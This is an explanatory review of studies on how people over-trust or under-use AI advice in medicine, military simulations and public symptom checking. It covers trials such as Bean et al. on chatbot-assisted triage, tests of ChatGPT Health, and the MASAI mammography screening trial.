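Unlike these radiologists, doctors who use a chatbot choose when to ask it for advice. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether wrong advice still misleads doctors who are free to ignore it. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI and evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations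 with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored diagnostic reasoning at an average of 84.9% for the group given error-free advice and 73.3% for the group whose advice contained errors in three cases. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the second group's average probably includes some physicians who never saw a wrong recommendation.

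### Robots in an emergency

The best-known early result outside medicine is from 2016, when Paul Robinette and colleagues simulated a fire. Participants first followed a guide robot to a meeting room, and for half of them the robot made obvious mistakes on the way. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm, and the robot pointed away from the door participants had entered through. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it make mistakes.

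In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played the operator of an armed drone after being reminded that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked as showing enemies and four as showing civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say from memory whether it had been marked as showing enemies or civilians, and how confident they were. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but they didn't know that its advice was random.

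In the first experiment, 135 participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Their initial answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. Taking the advice seriously was likely to make anyone less accurate. People who are right 72% of the time are also right in about 72% of the cases where a random adviser contradicts them, so the advice to switch was usually bad.

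The second experiment, with 423 people online, had a worse result. Participants reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is below chance. They also reversed about two-thirds of their decisions on whether to fire. The robot's appearance made little difference. People switched 67.9% of the time when a humanlike figure disagreed, and 65.1% of the time when the advice came as text from a plain machine.

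Holbrook and colleagues point out that the task doesn't resemble real military procedure, that participants had no relevant expertise, and that nobody told them during the task whether they or the robot had been right. They therefore had no direct way to learn that the robot was useless. Even so, they were more likely to switch when their first answer had been wrong.

### When people resist advice

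In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had spent three months doing command exercises with an assistant. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for 21. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians'. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers (6 million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians (4 million deaths). After they chose, the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians.

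Thirty cadets, or 48%, changed their answer, and the share was almost the same whether the advice came from the robot or the person. Many of the others refused on principle. They wrote that soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians had not, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again.

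The cadets' dilemma had no correct answer, so changing one's mind was not a mistake in the way it was for Holbrook's drone operators. Every cadet also received advice, so the study can't show how many would have changed their answers if they had only been asked again. The comparison is still useful because a cadet who believes that armies must not kill civilians can test a recommendation against that belief, while the drone operators could test it only against a fading memory of an image.

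People can also reject advice they ought to take. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Mary Dzindolet and others in which people looking for camouflaged soldiers in photographs preferred their own judgment to that of a more accurate aid. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost more trust in an algorithm they saw make a forecasting error than in a human who made the same error. Seeing a mistake does not always make people cautious, however, since Robinette's participants followed their robot after seeing it fail.

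In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) describe a trial in which doctors may have underused good advice. They gave some physicians a language model as well as their usual resources, and others only the usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

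In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks where they created content showed more gain. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

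A person and an AI can together outperform the better of the two only if the person knows when to defer, and people who are worse at a task are usually also worse at judging who is right about it. This average comes from many kinds of work, mostly work in which errors can't kill anyone, so it can't show whether a particular alarm will help a given ward. It is still evidence against assuming that a hospital will get the best of both by pairing a person with an AI.

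### Why people follow wrong advice

People defer to AI partly because they doubt their own answers. In Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment, when the robot disagreed, people who kept their answer had been 66% confident in it on average, while those who switched had been 49% confident. People who thought the robot more intelligent also switched more often. It is reasonable for someone who is guessing to defer to a reliable source, but these people mistakenly believed the robot was reliable when nothing it had done showed that it was.

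*Anchoring* is people's tendency to keep their estimates too close to a number they have already seen. A nurse who reads "12% risk" before she has made up her mind may start from that figure and adjust too little. In Morey and colleagues' experiment, the marked-up vital signs had a similar but weaker effect without the percentage, as one would expect if the number had its own influence. But the marks also steer attention towards some readings and away from others, so the experiment can't separate anchoring from the effect of directing attention.

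Many people also average their own answer with the advice. Love and colleagues asked 89 people to estimate the proportion of blue and orange dots in a display, showed them a machine's recommendation and let them answer again. They measured the effect with the *weight of advice*, which is (B − A)/(R − A), where A is the first answer, R the recommendation and B the second answer. Someone who says 40, sees a recommendation of 60 and moves to 46 gives the advice a weight of 6/20, or 0.3. This weight is typical of earlier studies.

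An average weight of 0.3 can also come from someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30%. Love and colleagues therefore followed each person through many trials. Most commonly, people moved a fixed fraction of the way toward the recommendation, however far it was from their own answer. Some people gave less weight to more distant recommendations, and others gave them more.

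Averaging works well when both parties make errors of similar size in different directions, because the errors partly cancel out, but it works badly when one of them is far off. Suppose a nurse would rate her concern about a bleeding patient at 8 out of 10, while the alarm's rating is equivalent to a 2. If she gives the alarm a weight of 0.3, her rating drops to 8 − 0.3 × 6, or 6.2. If she calls a doctor only at 7 or above, she won't call, even though she relied mainly on her own judgment. A larger error by the alarm would lower her rating further. Someone who grew suspicious of advice that differed greatly from their own view would have some protection, but most of Love's participants did not do this.

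Finally, people may stop checking a system that has been working well. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari while a robot at home fed their cat. Each day they could either go on a trip or drive to a village to check that the robot had worked and call for help if it hadn't. The robot worked almost perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed three days in a row, and the cat died if its owner had gone on the trips instead of checking. People checked less and less as the robot kept working. This pattern would be familiar on a hospital ward, where every check takes time and nearly all of them find nothing wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more when advice is harder to verify.

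AI can also prompt people to look harder. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed their readings after seeing an AI's output. Some said it had drawn their attention to something they had missed, which involves looking at the image again. Others said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment, and they may have changed their readings without another look. When residents became more or less confident without changing a reading, trust was the main reason.

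### What reduces overreliance

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help users spot an AI's bad reasoning, as many developers hope, by showing some clinicians which parts of a chest X-ray had influenced the model. The areas highlighted for the biased model had little to do with the illness, so attentive clinicians had good reason to doubt its advice. Even with these explanations, accuracy was 9.1 points lower than without AI, compared with 11.3 points lower when clinicians saw no explanation. The difference of about two points could be due to chance.

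Explanations also had little benefit in other experiments. The marks on the vital signs made no significant difference to nurses who also saw the AI's percentage, and Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) concludes from the study that explanations are not a guaranteed fix. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the image areas behind each prediction raised it to 88.5%, a further increase that could be due to chance.

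A language model can write out its reasoning, which might be easier to check than a coloured patch on a scan. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested this by having physicians answer before seeing the model's response, after seeing it, and again after seeing its reasoning. When the response was misleading, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not help. The physicians rated the misleading responses lower, so they seem to have noticed something wrong. However, the estimates are extremely imprecise, and an unchanged answer may show only that the model failed to help.

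Warnings do not seem to be enough to keep people from following wrong advice. Holbrook's robot told people it could be wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after being told the system was unreliable. A general warning does not help them tell which advice to doubt.

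Holbrook's participants recorded an answer and their confidence in it before seeing the robot's advice, then abandoned most of the answers the robot disagreed with. Deciding first should prevent anchoring, but it did not stop them from deferring to the robot. Recording an answer in advance still lets a hospital compare it with the final decision and see whether nurses keep changing correct ratings to match the alarm.

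Holbrook and colleagues suggest stronger versions of this idea, such as requiring people to think for a period before the advice appears, or showing advice only on request. They cite work by Zana Buçinca and others in which such measures reduced overreliance when people planned healthy meals. Advice on request did not prevent the harm in Qazi's trial, where physicians chose whether to consult ChatGPT. A compulsory pause would also endanger a patient whose heart has stopped.

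Qazi's physicians also had 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so training may have reduced the harm, but it did not remove it. Long experience on the job helped the radiologists more visibly. Morey and colleagues nevertheless write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, so a hospital should not assume that its senior staff will.

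The most encouraging result came from showing physicians confidence ratings for the AI's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which followed in 2026, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score averaged the judgments of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the group that saw only the recommendations, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

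Unlike a general warning, the traffic light shows doctors which recommendation to examine more closely. Half the recommendations were sound, so doctors could not have done well by rejecting everything. But the researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice themselves, and there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same errors. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, similar models may make it too, for the same reason that different versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. The light could then be green for a wrong diagnosis, and a doctor might trust that diagnosis more than without the light. A fair test would use errors that the models made themselves.

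### What a simulation leaves out

A nurse reading a case on a screen in an experiment knows that nobody will die if she gets it wrong. Fear could make people more careful, or quicker to follow whatever seems to offer a way out. Ullrich and colleagues note that people did not follow a faulty robot in Robinette's earlier studies, which used virtual environments, but did follow one in a real building full of smoke. They suggest that danger may increase overtrust, perhaps because people feel that the robot shares responsibility for the outcome. The comparison doesn't prove this, because a virtual building differs from a real one in other ways, but it does mean that researchers can't assume people would resist bad advice more firmly if their lives depended on it.

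Nobody in these experiments has to explain a death to a family or a court. Accountability might lead a doctor to check the AI's advice more carefully, or to follow it if that is safer for her career. Researchers can ask participants to justify their answers, but they can't put participants' careers at risk.

Another limitation is that most participants use the tool for only an hour or so. The cadets used their assistant for three months, which is unusually long for this kind of research. Over several years, a nurse might learn which patients the alarm misjudges and become better at catching its errors than any experiment would suggest. She might also stop checking, as the cat owners did, or lose some of the skill needed to notice a mistake.

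The cases are also tidier than real ones. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks. Doctors reading a written case already have the relevant facts, but with a real patient they have to decide what to ask, and early advice may affect which questions they think of. However, they can examine a real patient again, which the participants could not do.

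The experiments also contain far more AI errors than an acceptable tool should make. The AI's suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch's experiment and for three of six cases in Qazi's. Researchers need this many errors to measure their effect, but people who keep meeting errors may become suspicious. They would then catch a smaller share of errors on a real ward, where errors are rare and they have come to trust the tool. The mix of patients can also affect how people respond. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they call an image suspicious when the set contains more cancers than usual.

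Overall accuracy also depends on how often the suggestions are wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestions in Dratsch's experiment were right and 19.8% when they were wrong. If 30% of suggestions were wrong, the radiologists would be right 0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8, or about 62%, of the time. If only 2% were wrong, and they responded to each error in the same way, they would be right 78.5% of the time. An experiment can estimate how people respond to wrong suggestions, but a hospital needs records of the tool's use on its own patients to find out how often the tool will be wrong there.

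## Experiments in which the public asks a chatbot about symptoms or danger

When someone at home asks a chatbot about their own symptoms, the joint system consists of the chatbot and its user. A nurse who doubts a rating can examine the patient, but this person has nobody to examine them. A doctor knows which questions to ask, but a patient has to guess which details matter and may leave out the one that would change the answer. The patient must then decide whether to believe the reply, with no medical training, perhaps in pain, and perhaps with no previous experience of the illness.

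Garcia and colleagues warn that illness can also change how psychiatric patients read a chatbot's reply. A psychiatrist might see from a patient's face that they had taken a remark the wrong way, but a chatbot that receives only typed text cannot.

### A randomised trial with 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine falling ill. Each person worked through up to two of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly gets a severe headache, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right response to each scenario. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers,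 had listed the conditions worth considering.

The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, one running on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+. The fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later searched the conversations for mentions of relevant conditions.

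| | Right level of care, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

People using the chatbots named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases. The group without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Chatbot users chose the right level of care in less than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the group without one. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

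For safety, the level of care matters more than the diagnosis, because a student who calls an ambulance for the wrong reason still gets to hospital. Even when given the full scenario, the models were much worse at choosing the level of care than at diagnosis. If every user had passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly, they would still have chosen the wrong level of care in about 44% of cases. Better conversations alone would therefore not have made these chatbots safe guides to when to seek help.

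People who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the group without a chatbot to recommend language models for medical purposes, although their own decisions had been no better. They could not have known this, because nobody told them which answers were right. A patient at home often cannot tell whether a chatbot helped either, because most minor symptoms go away whatever the advice was.

The participants were paid £2.25 to work from a written description of symptoms they did not have. A real patient can notice things the description leaves out, and has more reason to keep asking. The models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical questions, but say it is unclear whether their users will do any better. The tests of newer models described below had no human users, so they can't show whether users would.

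### Where the conversations lost the answer

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full scenario, and in about 69% of conversations with users. Users included a relevant condition in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time, so the larger drop came after the chatbot had mentioned one. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which required only one correct condition and didn't penalise wrong ones, and so favoured longer lists.

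The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and in only seven of those did the user mention more symptoms later. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Other users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the chatbot little opportunity to suggest anything else.

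In the most alarming example, two people given the headache scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign of bleeding, though Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency in the model. The error could have been avoided if the first person had mentioned the sudden onset or if the model had asked how the headache began, as a doctor would have.

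Some mistakes came from the model alone. In one conversation, a chatbot recommended part of an American phone number and also the Australian emergency number. Some users without medical training noticed that a chatbot had misunderstood and steered it back to a correct conclusion.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers usually measure a model's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues took 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a widely used collection, and compared each model's score with the results of the people who used it. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results. In several cases a model scored more than 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. An exam question contains every relevant fact and a list of possible answers,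 so exam scores don't measure failures to obtain the facts or communicate the answer.

A second language model can play the patient as a cheaper substitute for human users. The researchers ran 300 conversations with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, well below the 95% the models achieved alone. So the simulation reproduced some of the loss of information, though real people lost far more. Simulated patients were right about the level of care 57.3% of the time, almost the same as the models alone, so the simulation reproduced none of the loss on that measure.

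The simulated patients also poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one, while real people given the same scenario varied. When simulated users of GPT-4o did 10 percentage points better on one scenario than on another, real users did only about 3 points better. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between how simulated and real users performed.

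Developers still use this kind of test. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance*, for example, describes a validation that compares physicians' judgments with a symptom tool's advice in simulated encounters. Such a comparison can catch bad advice about clearly described cases before anyone uses the tool, but it can't show whether a frightened person would describe their case clearly or follow the advice.

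### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Mount Sinai health system in New York tested how well it could *triage*, or judge how urgently someone needs care. Their results appear in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

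The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with test results and vital signs and one with only symptoms and medical history. Each of the resulting 60 cases had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had difficulty getting care. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), three physicians judged the urgency of each case using guidelines from 56 medical societies. ChatGPT Health could not ask questions and had to pick one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for going to the emergency department immediately.

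ChatGPT Health drew attention for rating 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. That figure represents 33 of 64 answers, and the 64 covered only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health rated the urgency too low in 28 of 32 answers about an asthma attack that an inhaler had only partly relieved, and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In the published asthma answers, it treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, even when test results pointed to failing lungs.

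The researchers also tested stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers about these four illnesses. Across all six illnesses, it rated 33 of 192 emergencies (about 17%) too low. Neither percentage estimates how often it would miss emergencies in real use, because the researchers chose the illnesses and gave each the same number of variants. The results suggest that it handled unmistakable emergencies well but was unreliable when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to develop.

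The chatbot also erred by recommending more care than patients needed. It did so in 64.8% of answers when patients could safely have stayed at home, and in 95.3% when those patients supplied no test results. In borderline cases, its advice shifted in 13.3% of answers when someone had played down the symptoms and in 3.3% when nobody had. Race and gender made no significant difference, but the numbers were too small to rule out a substantial effect.

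OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said that it built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it at that stage. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said an earlier study had used an older version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since corrected some of the problems.

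### How much the question format matters

Independent researchers have partly supported OpenAI's objection. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used both the original wording and a version rewritten as a patient might phrase it, and asked for either a single letter or an ordinary written answer. Two language models then converted the written answers into letters.

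| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Rated too low, asthma and ketoacidosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Written | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Written | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the highest emergency figure was three times the lowest. All the written answers that counted as not urgent enough were classed as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Many were more careful than that category suggests. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers considered most safe.

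An earlier experiment by the same group found the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care for an asthma case in all 25 written answers and in none of 25 letter answers. A test that uses only one format can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is. Because the models gave a new answer each time, the researchers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the advice and how much from the scoring.

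The 51.6% is therefore a poor measure of ChatGPT Health's safety, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to the product. The newer models recommended the emergency department in only 4 of 12 answers to the original prompt about asthma without test results, though the reviewing physician doubted that this patient needed to go there immediately.

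Advice such as "go to hospital if your ketones are high" also relies on the patient to have a meter, use it correctly and act on the reading. Bean's participants did badly at a simpler task, choosing among two or three suggestions on a screen.

OpenAI may be right that follow-up questions would produce better advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 37% of written answers contained a question to the patient, and they call for a test in which the patient's replies follow a fixed script. Such a test would show whether a model asks the right questions. Someone would have to repeat Bean's experiment with current models to learn whether people answer them usefully.

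Other tests suggest that results depend on the product. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that a tool made for physicians tended to err on the side of caution. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8% of answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Each percentage is based on only 50 answers, so the true figure for ChatGPT-5.5 could plausibly be from about 2% to 19%.

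### Messages about suicide

OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health to show an alert with a crisis line number when a user seems to be at high risk of suicide. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 224 messages based on seven scenarios, and the alert appeared in 41. For two of the patients described, adding blood test results changed how often it appeared, though the results have little to do with whether either patient needs a crisis line. For one, who had a method in mind, the alert appeared in all 16 messages without the results and in none of the 16 with them. For the other, whose antidepressant had failed, it appeared in 7 of the 16 messages without the results and in all 16 with them.

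The figures look more erratic than the researchers' description of the alerts as inverted relative to risk. The alert appeared in 17% of messages from people with a method in mind, in 24% of messages from people actively considering suicide without one, and in 6% of messages from a patient whose suicidal thoughts were passive. That patient got two alerts, while four of the six patients who were actively considering suicide got none. These figures cover only the alert, and an answer without one could still have urged the person to get help.

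*Large language models for late-life depression* reports that in cases that called for a crisis response, ChatGPT gave a complete one in 12 of 30 answers, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4. An incomplete response is not necessarily dangerous. Across all cases, reviewers found major safety errors in 5.6% of ChatGPT's answers, 10% of Gemini's and 16.7% of Doubao's.

Tests with single messages miss a danger that builds over weeks of conversation. A person may mention suicide early and, a hundred messages later, ask something that looks harmless by itself. In August 2025, after a family sued it over a death, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer.

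That October OpenAI reported that, after an update to its GPT-5 model, 91% of the model's answers met the company's standards, up from 77%, in an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. It also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations. OpenAI picked the conversations, set the standards and did the scoring, so the figures are better evidence that the model improved than of how safe it became. The test of ChatGPT Health's alerts came three months later. A better model evidently didn't guarantee that the alert would work, so a developer has to test each safeguard in the product that people use.

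### People with no one else to ask

Whether an imperfect chatbot helps depends on what its users would have done without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people are having an emergency, and that a chatbot sends 80 of them to hospital and reassures the other 20. If only 60 would have gone without it, 20 more people get treatment. If 90 would have gone, ten fewer do. The same chatbot could therefore save lives among people who tend to put off seeking help and lead to more deaths among people who don't.

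Many people with no doctor nearby can still use a search engine, and in Bean's experiment a chatbot was no better than a search engine for choosing care and worse for recognising the illness. But the participants lived in the UK, where the NHS publishes reliable advice in plain English. A chatbot might compare better in a language with few good medical websites, which the experiment did not test. Garcia and colleagues cite early signs that chatbots can help people with panic disorder or compulsive behaviour, who may otherwise wait a long time for any treatment.

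Needless caution also burdens these people more. Being told to see a doctor is a small inconvenience in a city, but someone three hours from a clinic may lose a day's pay by going, and may stop listening after a few false alarms. ChatGPT Health's ratings didn't change significantly when patients mentioned trouble getting care, which is mildly reassuring because a heart attack is just as urgent for someone without a car.

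People who can't afford a doctor will often use a free chatbot. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, reports OpenAI's claim that its free default model now performs about as well as its most advanced ones on the company's own health evaluations. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the company began opening its health features to users across the United States in July 2026, and those users can connect their medical records. Records could supply the history and medicines that people forget to mention, but not new details such as whether tonight's headache came on suddenly.

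## Trials and safety records of systems in real use

Once people use a tool on real patients or real roads, researchers can measure what happens to those exposed to it. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the tool at random, so a difference between the groups too large to be luck must come from the tool. But few trials are big enough to count rare deaths. Records kept after deployment cover far more people, but the people who used the tool may differ from those who didn't, and many failures go unrecorded.

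### Mammography screening in Sweden

In Sweden's national screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with screening in which software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two mammography screening arrangements. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers that radiologists detected. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) covers the cancers they missed.

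| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers. They recalled 83 more women, but 76 more of the women they recalled had cancer, so false alarms hardly increased.

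The trial's main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed after a screening that found nothing, either before the next screening round or within two years of the woman's last screening. The trial aimed to show that AI support was not much worse than standard reading, and the researchers decided beforehand to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. This result falls narrowly within the limit, but it does not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

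It is less clear what finding the 76 extra cancers meant for the women who had them. The trial assigned women to the two groups at random, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. If the extra cancers had all been about to cause symptoms, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers than the other group, but it had only about 11 fewer. Chance may explain part of the gap. Most of the remaining cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening or would never have caused harm. Finding the second kind is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy.

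*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which is the kind screening is meant to find. But nobody can tell from a small tumour's size alone whether it would have grown, and 23 of the 76 were *in situ*, meaning they had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. Later screening rounds could help to settle this, because if AI support mostly finds cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer in the AI group next time. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

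A major strength of MASAI is that it tested radiologists and software working together. Some radiologists probably accepted a wrong score or overlooked a cancer that the software had not marked, as people did in the experiments with deliberate errors. The trial's totals include any resulting harm, and the AI group still did at least as well as the control group. Studies without random assignment have found similar gains. In two that the expert panel cites, detection was 17% and 18% higher.

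MASAI's result applies to Transpara 1.7, the version the researchers tested. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but it did no better on interval cancers. The newer version is probably at least as good, but a clinic that used it under MASAI's rules would send a different set of women to a second radiologist, and no trial has measured the effects.

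### A safety check in Kenyan clinics

At Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi, most patients see a clinical officer, who has trained for three years and then worked for a year under supervision. Penda's AI Consult sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and displays a green, yellow or red light. Green means no concerns, and yellow offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. Red brings up a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing but can disregard.

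Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. Penda had randomly given the AI decision-support tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran without showing its warnings, so the researchers could see which ones would have appeared. Physicians who didn't know about the tool then rated the records of 5,666 visits. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits.

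These physicians judged visits from the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better documentation rather than better care. Two physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This small difference could be due to chance, and around 60% of patients did not answer. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

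At first, clinicians who could see the tool's warnings left red ones unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits, about the same as colleagues who couldn't see them. Penda then made the software faster, assigned coaches and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers, and the figure fell to 20%. Clinicians also began to trigger red warnings in fewer visits, down from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning from the tool, though they may also have learned what to write to avoid a warning.

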